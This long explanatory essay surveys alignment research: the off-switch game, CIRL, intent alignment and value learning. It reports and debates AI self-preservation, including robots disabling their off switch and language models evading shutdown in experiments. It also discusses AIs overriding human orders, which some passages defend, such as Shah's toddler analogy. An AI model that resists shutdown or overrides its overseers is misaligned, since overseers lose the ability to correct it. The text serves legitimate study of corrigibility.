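- They can pay the robot exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing, an idea called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version this works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little and fails if avoiding it brings a small profit, for example because the button's hardware has another use.

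Carey also tests a safeguard that Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had proposed for detecting a bad model. Their robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action and always carries out the bad one. Its predictions look perfect because it sees the human choose "the action" every time. It passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely.

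Carey invented the 10% fault rate and the loss of 50, so the games are not evidence of how common such errors would be. He objects that people most need the off switch when something in the machine has gone wrong, but the guarantee from uncertainty holds only when the relevant parts are working correctly. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it even if the system's prior and reward function were wrong. He thought such a system could probably be described within the CIRL framework, though he did not provide one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, cites his result as showing that an AI may still be incorrigible if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified.

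### What Shah and Russell replied

Shah agreed that a robot with wrong beliefs about the reward would probably disobey a shutdown order, but he denied that learning everything is dangerous in itself. He argued that once a machine with correct beliefs has nothing left to learn, it will know that people like to be happy and do not like to be killed, so maximising the reward it has learned should go well. He thought the two critiques were worrying only if nobody can put even a reasonable prior over reward functions, which he called quite a strong claim.

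According to Shah's account of the book, Russell replies that a machine should never give any hypothesis zero probability. Its prior should be expandable, starting with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and adding more whenever the existing ones explain the data badly. In the limit it might reach a universal prior, which includes every computable hypothesis. The AI in Alexander's story would then notice that neither the paperclip hypothesis nor the staple hypothesis explains why people are screaming. Shah thought this could work in principle but saw two practical obstacles: the computation may be infeasible, and human preferences change over time.

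The expandable prior is a good answer to the paperclip story, where the truth was missing from the list, but a weaker answer to Carey. A prior that included the correct sign would let the robot treat the shutdown order as evidence of its own fault, but the programmers who write that prior can make mistakes too. An expandable prior also does not correct a bad model of the human, a possibility Shah himself raised. The robot in the tea-tin example would conclude that Ann prefers coffee even if its prior included every possible drink.

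Shah also thought that the off-switch game ends too soon. In the model, a robot that Ann switches off gets 0 and the game ends. A robot with a longer future might disable the switch, do nothing for a while, and observe her until it understood why she wanted it off. Shah thought this was not great but "hardly a catastrophic outcome", since the robot would stay idle until it knew how to be useful.

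Russell made a similar argument in 2022, when Alexander published comments from him and Yudkowsky. He treated "do nothing, keep observing" as just another action. The robot will ask first unless it is sure that people would permit this, since even an idle machine might be blocking a railway line. Russell saw no problem if the action is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, when it may still be uncertain. He added that the machine can foresee this point and will protect itself now in order to reach it. His reply is strongest against an idle robot that has already disabled its switch, because Ann cannot stop the robot if it later draws the wrong conclusion from its observations.

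The two also disagreed about objectives that are only slightly wrong. Alexander had written that the AI would resist shutdown even if its objective differed from the true one by 1% or 0.1%. Russell replied that if maximising a slightly wrong objective gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would still probably be far better off than through their own efforts. That follows if the 0.1% measures the loss to people, but not if it measures the mistake in the machine's specification. Carey's games show that a small mistake in specification can cause a large loss, since a single wrong sign made an outcome worth −50 look like one worth 54. Yudkowsky expected this sort of result from any learning rule that anyone knows how to state. He thought the machine would finish learning with an average objective so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people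 care about.

Later, Shah answered the objection that an assistance agent might refuse to be switched off. He argued that parents who cared only about their toddler's interests would not kill themselves because the toddler, in a fit of anger, wished them dead. An assistant that knows what a person really wants may likewise be right to ignore what the person demands in the moment. He also thought such a machine would take great care to learn about the reward. With billions of years to improve the universe, it could sensibly spend a thousand of them on a single bit of information about the reward, provided the bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

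He restricted this defence to assistants whose reward space and human model are exactly right. He agreed that nobody knows how to specify either, and that the safety margins might be very narrow, so that a small error in the human model could lead to catastrophe. But he was not convinced that the margins were that narrow, because people provide a great deal of evidence that they do not want to be murdered, and the human model would have to be quite badly wrong for an assistant to miss it.

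### Is the machine mistaken, or is obedience the wrong aim?

One way to sort these disagreements is to assume the robot's prior, reward function and human model are all correct and see which objections remain.

If the machine's model is correct, the problem Carey describes goes away, as he says, because the theorems apply. So does the danger in Alexander's story. Alexander suggested that Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct, and most of the published exchange supports him. Russell objected that the AI in the story is certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its prior ruled out everything else. Yudkowsky claimed that nobody can write a correct learning rule, not that a machine with one would do harm.

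One of Yudkowsky's objections survives. He wrote that a perfect learning rule would produce a "sovereign", a machine good enough to act on people's behalf without correction, and that it would still not let anyone switch it off. He concludes that the work on uncertainty contributes nothing to corrigibility, even if it succeeds at something better. In the toddler comparison, Shah accepts that the machine would behave this way but concludes that nothing is wrong. The remaining dispute is about whether people should want a machine to obey them when it knows better.

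Formal work supports the view that robots sometimes should not obey orders. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell found that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on her underlying preferences can do better for her than one that follows her orders exactly.

Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, show that a robot can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that suits one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

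| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff over all four cases is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. The gain comes from the case where she would have refused code that suited her system.

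The assistant has the right objective here and bypasses her for her own benefit. It would not need to if it could tell her which code it had. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But they also found that partly closing the information gap, by giving the human more information or the AI less, sometimes made the AI defer less often. So specifying the objective correctly would not settle how much deference to ask for. The case for an override is still strong when a machine's objective might be wrong, because nobody outside the machine can easily tell justified disobedience from Carey's sign error.

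### A machine that tries to do what its operator wants

Garber and colleagues point out that the off-switch game gives acting without permission the same payoff as acting with it. But Ann may not want her robot to disable its switch, even when the papers turn out to be rubbish. Suppose being bypassed lowers her payoff by k. In the earlier example, acting at once is then worth 20p − 10 − k, and the robot waits whenever e is below 1 − p + k/10. With k = 1, a robot that is 95% confident waits if the error rate is below 15%, up from 5%. Even a robot that is certain waits if the rate is below 10%. Its deference no longer vanishes as it learns, though a large enough benefit could still outweigh k.

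A machine that is merely trying to do what its operator wants, in Christiano's sense, would start from what the operator wants for the switch. If Ann wants to be able to turn the machine off, disabling the switch goes against her wishes, however good the machine's plan for the papers. The machine does not have to calculate whether she is reliable enough to deserve a veto. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives a similar example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. He explains the case by distinguishing what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given certain conditions, such as a request.

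Such a machine might still mishandle the switch because it misunderstands what Ann wants, but "leave the switch alone" is much easier to learn than everything she values, and she can say it outright. It might also mishandle the switch when her wishes conflict. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow it cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

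Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion about whether the user cared more about the maths or the shutdown, although this doesn't easily explain Grok 4's behaviour under the first instruction. The models had no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt their task, and no harm depended on whether it happened.

The word "trying" also assumes a lot. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) likewise objects that the off-switch game assumes an AI that is already trying to serve the human's utility function, which is itself a hard open problem. It instead modifies whatever goal a machine has so that the machine accepts updates to that goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine separate objectives in a strict order of priority, with deference and access to the switch ranked above task reward, so that confidence about the task cannot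 outweigh them. According to *The Veto Variable*, Christiano suggests that training could instil the disposition. If developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, they may get a machine that accepts correction and also tends to remain correctable.

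## Christiano's 2018 definition of intent alignment

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, a short post dated 7 April 2018, Christiano called an AI A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Under this definition, the alignment problem is how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reposted the piece that November, and much of the argument about it took place in the comments there.

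### The assistant who buys apples

Christiano explains the definition by comparing the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Suppose the assistant believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because the definition uses what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, on which the assistant only has to be trying to do what H wants under that description. The assistant would not be aligned on the *de re* reading, because the particular thing the assistant is trying to do, buying apples, is not what H wants.

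An aligned AI can therefore still make many mistakes, so the definition doesn't guarantee good outcomes. The AI might misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that Ann would mind. It might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant everything about Ann would make him a better assistant but no more aligned in this sense. The definition may not apply to a system too simple to recognise Ann or communicate with her.

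Christiano also leaves out part of the problem of working out which thing is right, but an aligned AI still has to try to find out. Ann's assistant should decide whether to ask about the fruit by considering how much it matters to her, how sure he is, and how annoying the question would be. The drinks robot did the same calculation with numbers. The assistant may get this wrong too, and stay silent when he should have asked. Christiano does include in the alignment problem the task of defining "what H wants" well enough for a machine to act on it.

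He chose this narrower definition because broader ones include many subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. He admitted his definition was "extremely imprecise". He expected it to correspond to some sharper concept, but thought this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress.

### The principal–agent problem

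In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose aims may differ. Christiano's use of "alignment" came from this idea by way of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He had been calling his subject the control problem, as Bostrom did. In a 2017 email discussion with people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal–agent problem, the one between developers and the AI they build. Christiano later thought he might have misunderstood Bensinger, but he meant his definition to match this second problem. If the agent is trying to do what the principal wants, the developers seem to have solved it. The new name narrowed the subject slightly, because it excludes methods such as locking an AI in a secure box, which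 control the AI without changing what it is trying to do.

Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation makes a distinction close to Christiano's between motive and ability. Some failures happen because a system performs worse than its designers promised. The fatal crashes of cars on Tesla's Autopilot are an example, and better computer vision should make them rarer. Recommendation systems that promote polarising or addictive content, by contrast, do well at their stated objective, so improving their performance won't help. He reserves the term "alignment failures" for cases like these.

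The two accounts differ over where misalignment occurs. Hadfield-Menell places it between the objective a designer specifies and the goal they have in mind. The system isn't "trying" to game its objective, he says, because it cannot see the true goal. Christiano warns against inferring a machine's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but he thinks it would be wrong to conclude that this is what humans want. A system trained on a flawless objective might therefore still not meet his definition of alignment, so the definition covers the inner alignment problem, which a CIRL game cannot express.

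### Shah's two ways to divide the problem

One reader later nominated the post for the site's annual review "primarily for Rohin's comment". In that comment, Shah described two ways to divide the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. The first, which he called the definition–optimisation decomposition, is to define the behaviour we want and then work out how to obtain it. Ambitious value learning is an attempt at the definition. He read Christiano as proposing a motivation–competence decomposition instead, in which we first build an AI that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

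If the task is to run Ann's household, definition–optimisation requires a function that scores every possible outcome for the household, including ones nobody has thought of, and then a planner that reliably maximises that score. With motivation–competence, the builders start with a robot that is trying to help Ann, however clumsily, and improve its skills afterwards.

Shah favoured motivation–competence mainly because it isolates the urgent part of the problem, which is motivation. An AI that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but he thought they were much less likely to cause human extinction, though he acknowledged that building an unaligned successor could. By contrast, definition–optimisation requires both a correct definition and a robust optimiser.

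He also expected small errors in an AI's motivation to do less damage than small errors in a definition. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a reliable guide once someone optimises for it, so a slightly wrong definition can produce a very bad outcome. An AI whose motivation was only slightly wrong might help its makers correct it. Shah was optimistic about this, but said a lot depended on what "slightly" meant.

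People show that good motivation is possible. Shah could imagine a human who was sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. Researchers had also spent some time modelling AI systems as expected utility maximisers, with many negative results and few positive ones. Finally, the motivation–competence split allows ongoing interaction between a person and a machine, which the definition–optimisation split either rules out or handles awkwardly.

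Shah also saw drawbacks to motivation–competence. It is informal, whereas definition–optimisation can use the mathematics of expected utility. So little work had been done on motivation–competence that nobody could be sure progress was possible. He also expected many researchers to argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like an expected utility maximiser, so that the old problems return under either description. He did not find this argument compelling, and answered it in his essays on value learning.

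His comment doesn't place CIRL in either decomposition. In a later talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment*, Shah listed CIRL as a type of value learning, which he called the main proposed way to solve the specification problem. That puts CIRL on the definition side. Carroll (2018) treats it the same way in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*. He reports that Christiano's definition had gained "a decent amount of traction", then surveys methods within the expected utility framework and presents them all as instances of CIRL.

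But CIRL also has the back-and-forth between person and machine that Shah found missing from definition–optimisation. When he reviewed Christiano's post for the annual review, he described CIRL as a formal version of an aligned agent in a toy setting, and intent alignment as a "generalization" of it. An AI trying to help Ann has reason to keep track of what she might want and to gather evidence about it. He hoped that intent alignment would produce this behaviour without CIRL's modelling assumptions, such as the assumption that the human has a fixed reward function and already knows it.

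| Approach | In definition–optimisation | In motivation–competence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | Supplies the definition | Can wait until a well-motivated AI is able to help with it |
| CIRL | Defines the best assistant, whose policy someone must then compute | Stipulates the motive, so inference and planning are matters of competence |
| Intent alignment | Has no natural place, since it doesn't define good behaviour | Is the motivation half |

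### Well-meaning machines and human values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, agreed with most of Shah's comment but objected that the division moves urgent problems into the competence half, where they look less important. Two of these problems were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

Dai also feared that aligned AIs could corrupt human values by accident. Machine learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike the ones they trained on, and he saw no reason to think human values were any more robust. A helpful AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent games and social media far more addictive than today's. While looking for ways to improve the world, it might in effect be searching for options that people misjudge.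 If someone asked it for moral advice, it might sincerely offer an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai answered that realising this is easy but helping is much harder. He also asked how an AI could recognise a high-impact action before it knew what people valued. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think it vital to stop humanity from colonising space, and would then count effort spent on anything else as an irreversible loss. Alex Turner, who was developing a measure of impact, thought this objection was too strong. He had unpublished experiments in which an agent behaved as desired when penalised for changing its ability to achieve goals, even randomly chosen ones.

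Shah imagined people gradually widening the range of things an AI may do, and deliberating at length before approving anything drastic. Dai thought this relied too heavily on the people. He compared a human being to a badly designed AI that has convoluted code, is confused about its own goals, and has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. He argued that a much more powerful AI could not safely ask a person about just any action it was considering. It would have to break each question into smaller ones that the person could handle safely, and even an AI with excellent motives might be bad at this.

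Shah and Dai also disagreed about whether social measures could replace technical ones. Shah hoped that people could, for instance, agree to be cautious about technologies that might change their values. Dai asked why the same hope did not make the problem of motivation less urgent too, since people could also agree to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah answered that norms are easier to set before a technology is in use, and that AI development was already under way. This is a reason to expect some success with new norms, but it doesn't show that people would keep to them once breaking them became profitable.

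Christiano agreed that the corruption of values was a real problem, but he roughly estimated that it was a lower priority than alignment. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within twenty years, measured in subjective time, at more than one in three. In those cases he thought misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future. Together, these estimates give an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. He thought work on how society's values change was about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought the risk from well-meaning AI that corrupts values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived that soon.

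Dai and Christiano were closer to agreement on what to do. Dai counted about twenty full-time researchers working mostly on motivation and none on the corruption of values. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one, which would have put about two people on the corruption of values.

In December 2021, Christiano told Filan that, apart from misalignment, the risk he feared most concerned how people would work out what they want once machines did much of the thinking. A society that takes a bad path will probably end up content with the result, and nobody outside it can point out the mistake and let it try again. He counted this as a separate problem from alignment, though he thought the two were similar because people don't get many attempts at either.

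### Where motivation ends and competence begins

Dai also doubted that anyone could solve motivation and competence separately. A designer who has the right utility function can plug it into better and better optimisers, but there is no comparable way to make a well-motivated system more capable. Suppose researchers build a perfect imitation of someone who sincerely wants to help. It will be only as capable as that person, so they try to improve it by connecting it to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation then carelessly asks something that sets the oracle optimising for a disastrous end. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence.

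Shah first called the disaster a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw it. Dai pointed out that the combined system was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted. Shah then said that the combined system had no single motivation and he would not apply the division between motivation and competence to it. Christiano answered that the system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. As Dai noted, this makes alignment a property of a system in a situation, so it is unclear when anyone could call the system itself aligned.

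Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, thought the definition was too vague and, where it was clear, too weak. She argued that a well-meaning AI could mistakenly pursue a sophisticated and catastrophic plan. In her example, an AI becomes convinced that it is in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence and takes an irreversible action, believing its user would confirm it. She wanted researchers to state their assumptions about the world and then prove a limit on how much an AI could lose, as judged by the user's own values.

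Shah agreed that such mistakes were possible but saw no argument that they were more likely than an AI pursuing the wrong goal. He defended a rough criterion with an analogy in which someone must say whether heads or tails came up more often in 21 flips of a coin they cannot see. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never errs but has only a 50% chance of being built in time. Relying on machine A gives the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% for machine B, counting a blind guess if B isn't ready.

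Shah did not intend this as a model of the real choice. Machine A does well because most sequences are not close enough for one misreported flip to change the answer. In Kosoy's example, a single error would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The dispute over the word

Dai also objected to the name. Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, defined "AI alignment" as the research topic of developing advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes. Readers who knew that definition might think any optimism Christiano expressed about alignment applied to this much broader topic. Even where the meaning was clear, Dai felt that using the word in Christiano's sense implied agreement with Christiano's priorities. He suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad topic and calling the narrow one "motivation".

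Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to rank research implicitly, and said he should not have written the sentence about urgency. But he wanted to keep the word "alignment". An early MIRI text had called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and nearly everything people studied under that heading concerned pointing an AI in some direction. He also believed that Russell had chosen the word for the problem of aligning an AI's values with human values. "AI motivation" sounded to him like the study of machines' motives, and he expected people to find it aggressively anthropomorphic.

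Christiano objected that the broad definition excluded almost nothing. AI that makes better predictions may well produce better outcomes, so work that only made AI more capable would count as alignment research. He thought the whole field already had a name, "beneficial AI".

When the argument resumed in 2023, a critic of the narrow usage produced evidence that the Arbital definition dated from 2015. Christiano had also once used "AI alignment" for building systems that "robustly advance human interests". He conceded that the Arbital usage was older than his, but still thought it was an extremely bad definition. By then he was saying "intent alignment" when he wanted to be specific, which avoids most of the confusion.

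Researchers still use "alignment" in several senses. According to Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, the standard definition of "value alignment" is the task of giving AI systems goals or values that correspond in some way to what people value and what is in their interest. Paper Notes' *Position*, a summary of a paper on competing uses of "AI alignment", lists definitions including following human values and tuning models to their users' social norms. Christiano's sense remains in use on the forums where the dispute began. An August 2026 proposal for tests of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face links to Christiano's post.

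### Is an assistance-game robot intent-aligned?

Later discussion of the term separated four cases: an AI may intend to do what a person wants it to do, succeed in doing it, intend to achieve her true goals, or succeed in achieving them. Suppose Ann tells her robot to recycle the box of old papers, not knowing that her mother's letters are inside.

| | What Ann asks for | Ann's true goals |
|---|---|---|
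| The robot intends it | It sets out to recycle the box | It sets out to do what she would want if she knew what was inside |
| The robot achieves it | The box is gone | The letters are safe |

An assistance-game robot belongs in the top right cell. It serves the preferences that θ describes and treats Ann's instruction only as evidence about them. If "what H wants" means what H asks for, the robot is not intent-aligned when it overrides her instruction.

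Christiano meant "want" more broadly. He told Dai that he was referring to a hard-to-define idealisation, and that adding "truly" was only for emphasis. He thought that in ordinary English, too, an assistant has made a mistake if he fails to mention something that would completely change what a person wanted. Dai replied that most people use "want" for someone's present understanding of what they want, so readers would keep misunderstanding the definition. On Christiano's reading, the two top cells merge, and an assistance-game robot is intent-aligned provided that θ describes what Ann wants, including what she wants done about her orders and the off switch.

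The robot's place in the bottom row depends on luck and on what it knows. A robot that is correctly 95% sure the box contains rubbish may send it off without asking, and one time in twenty it will lose the letters. This is the same kind of mistake as buying apples for someone who prefers oranges.

It is harder to classify a robot with a wrong model of the human, such as the one that watches Ann make coffee because she cannot reach the tea. Kosoy raised this problem about inverse reinforcement learning. If the method infers an entirely wrong reward because its assumptions about human behaviour are inadequate, is it trying to do what the user wants and making a mistake, or optimising something unrelated? Shah thought the system she described was not intent-aligned, though he could see that the boundary was fuzzy.

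One way to tell the two apart is by what happens when the person objects. The assistant who bought apples will buy oranges once Ann says she prefers them. Carey's robot with the sign error would carry on even if it understood the human's shutdown order perfectly. It has the structure of an assistance-game robot, but it is not trying to do what the human wants.

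## Shah's 2018–2019 essays on value learning

When Rohin Shah turned to AI safety in 2017, he thought the way forward was to infer the correct utility function and optimise it. A utility function is like a reward function, but it can score a whole history of the world as well as a single state or action. Little more than a year later, he was arguing against this plan in *Value Learning* (2018), a sequence of essays on the Alignment Forum. He collected some of the essays from other researchers and wrote the rest himself, finishing in February 2019.

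### Learning everything a person values

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah starts from the specification problem, which is how to define the behaviour we want from an AI, leaving aside how to produce it. He doubts that anyone could write the definition by hand, since even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. But machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast number, so perhaps it could find the right utility function from data about how people behave. A machine that maximised this function could do better for people than they could do for themselves.

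Since the aim is only a definition, Shah allows the learner unlimited computing power and data. The learner could put Ann in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life, and see what she does. This removes several practical dangers, such as a machine acting on its estimate too early or relying on one that no longer holds in new circumstances. If the method still fails, faster computers would not fix it.

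To do better than people, a machine has to know when they make mistakes. If it assumes that a person always acts optimally, it will infer a reward function that the person's behaviour already maximises, so it can do no better than the person by maximising that function. In a December 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave the example of a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically and misses the deadline for a paper. A machine that assumed the student planned perfectly might conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. To help, it needs an account of the student's planning errors, which Shah calls a mistake model.

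### Telling preferences from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot supply the mistake model. They treated a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour. The machine sees the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Let R(a) be the total reward from a course of action a:

- A perfect planner with reward R chooses the a that maximises R(a).
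- A perfectly bad planner with reward −R chooses the a that minimises −R(a).
- Whatever minimises −R(a) also maximises R(a), so the two act identically.

If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. Shah illustrated this in the interview with a choice between an apple and an orange. If he takes the apple, he may like apples and be good at getting what he likes. Or he may like oranges and have a bias that always makes him choose the opposite of what he wants, in which case a machine that acted on this explanation would bring him oranges. He might also have no preference and always take the fruit on the left.

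This goes beyond the earlier difficulty that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which arises even when the person is known to plan perfectly. Simulated environments don't help, because the two planners behave identically in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough. The program for the perfectly bad planner is the program for the perfect one with a minus sign added, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

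People infer each other's aims all the time, so Shah thought they must be relying on some fairly simple assumptions. One might be that people choose nearly optimally when the consequences are obvious, which would rule out the possibility that someone always does the worst thing. Another might be that people make more mistakes on tasks that take more computation. People also assume that others think much as they do, and Shah had noticed that they are worse at inferring goals when this is less true. He had lived in both India and the United States, and Americans often seemed to him to have trouble understanding how Indians see family expectations.

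Shah had used deep learning to infer a person's biases along with the reward function. He assumed that people are often close to rational and that they plan in similar ways on similar tasks. In simplified settings, this method could do somewhat better than treating a biased person as optimal. He placed the results "somewhere in the middle, maybe more on the negative side".

Approximate assumptions may be good enough for a robot that fetches fruit, since Ann can send back the orange. But if a machine maximises the inferred function without further correction, nobody can fix its mistakes this way, so the theorem is a much bigger problem for ambitious value learning than for everyday guesses about what people want.

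In the comments, Wei Dai suggested a way to make the assumptions safer. The machine would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, for example in a supportive environment with time to think and talk. It would then learn the full utility function from the lives people would lead under those conditions. Shah replied that this proposal also has a mistake model, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most but could still be wrong. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, yet they might be better off if they let an AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Shah allowed that the machine might still infer a function close enough to the right one to produce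 a great future.

### Values that nobody has formed yet

Even a perfect mistake model would leave a problem that Shah described in the interview. If people could run as software and copy themselves, a rule of one vote per person would let a single voter decide every election by making millions of copies. Most people have never had to consider whether they would still want equal votes in that case, so their present behaviour gives little evidence of what they would choose. Shah expected a function inferred today to become "weirdly wrong in strange ways that we can't predict" as the world changed.

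Dai had raised a related doubt about the simulated environments. Someone with different experiences may become a different person with different values, so the learner's data might not describe any single set of preferences. Shah replied that, if so, the problem would affect any design in which an AI optimises an expected utility, not just value learning.

In the second part of the sequence, Shah asked whether an advanced AI has to be such an optimiser. A common argument is that it does, because an agent whose choices can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes act against its own interests. Shah answered that if a utility function can score whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to all others. So a machine that can be described as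 a maximiser need not have long-term goals, or any reason to resist people who try to correct it. This leaves room for other designs, though it doesn't show that anyone can build a useful one or that developers would choose it.

### Two senses of "narrow"

As an alternative, Shah considered narrow value learning. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), he describes it as producing the behaviour we want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest form is imitation, which limits the machine to its supervisor's level of skill. Learning from a person's judgements of behaviour can take the machine beyond that level, since someone can recognise a good soufflé without being able to make one. Shah put nearly all existing work on preference learning in this category, including most inverse reinforcement learning.

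Christiano had used "narrow value learning" to mean learning a person's subgoals and instrumental values, meaning things the person wants for the sake of something else. A robot that copies Ann's movements as she lays the breakfast table fits Shah's definition, because it does what she wants in a limited domain. It fits Christiano's only if it has learned what she is trying to achieve, such as having a clean cup at every place. Arbital likewise lists narrow value learners separately from imitation learners and from "approval-directed" agents, which take whatever action the user would most approve of.

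When a reader asked about the discrepancy, Shah said he had used the same term on purpose because he thought both definitions described the same thing. In his view, a machine that imitated people well enough would have to learn their instrumental goals to work effectively. That is plausible for a robot that has to lay the table in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a robot that only works in Ann's kitchen could manage by copying the movements alone.

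Instrumental values also go out of date. One reader said he would stop valuing dollars if he could no longer buy anything with them, and asked how the machine would detect the change. Shah answered that by default it wouldn't. He said it would take extra work to keep the machine doing what people wanted, and he knew of no literature on how to do it.

### Feedback instead of a finished plan

His January 2019 essay on interaction between people and AI is about this extra work. He compares ambitious value learning to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Someone who could predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car could in principle compute each turn of the wheel in advance, but in practice small errors would accumulate and the car would crash. Engineers instead build a controller that detects when the car has strayed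 and corrects it. For some motion tasks, they can prove that such a controller will reach its goal despite any disturbance up to a given size, which is usually impossible for a plan fixed in advance.

In this comparison, changes in human values and technology are the disturbances, and new information about what people want is the sensor reading. An AI that acted for centuries with only narrow knowledge of people's values would need a steady supply of this information. Shah also noted that the comparison fails in one respect, because the car's engineers know the destination but people do not fully know what they want. Somebody therefore also has to look after the process by which they find out.

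Shah saw a serious flaw in the obvious design, in which a machine acts to maximise its current estimate of the reward function and revises that estimate whenever new feedback arrives. Judged by its current estimate, the machine would do best to switch off the part of itself that learns.

Suppose the drinks robot is 82% sure that Ann prefers coffee to tea, and tomorrow she will tell it which she prefers. It will then serve her one drink each morning for a hundred mornings. Under the obvious design, it acts on its current best estimate, so it counts each coffee as 1 and each tea as 0. If it listens to her, it has an 18% chance of serving a hundred teas, so its expected total is 82. If it stops listening, it serves a hundred coffees, and its expected total is 100.

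The next essay considers a robot that keeps its uncertainty and takes it into account when it plans. It counts a drink as 1 only if Ann actually likes it. The robot expects a total of 82 if it stops listening and serves coffee every day, and 100 if it listens. The numbers are the same as before, but now the robot has a reason to go on learning.

Shah formalizes this as the CIRL game and regards the change of incentive as a real gain. But he says the game assumes away two other problems he had raised: people may not know what they want, and they may be unable to judge situations they can't understand. On the off switch, he accepts Carey's point about misspecified rewards and concludes that uncertainty about the reward is not a sufficient solution.

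Like Hadfield-Menell, Shah regarded CIRL as a tool for analysis, not a blueprint. He compared it to expected utility theory, which helps us understand human decisions even though people don't follow it. In a later reply to a reader, he said that researchers at CHAI and MIRI had thought a good deal about how an agent should reason about uncertain values. By then he worked more on the other half of the problem, getting a neural network to reason as its designers intended.

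### Learning what not to do

In his essay on norms, Shah proposed a more modest goal. If AI systems can avoid mistakes so bad that they end human progress, people can keep improving them until they do what people want. He argued that safety research should concentrate on what machines must not do, because ordinary AI research will go on teaching them what to do. Human children learn many such rules, such as not littering and not taking other people's things. Some rules go unstated, as when someone hires a cleaner and expects him not to break the vases.

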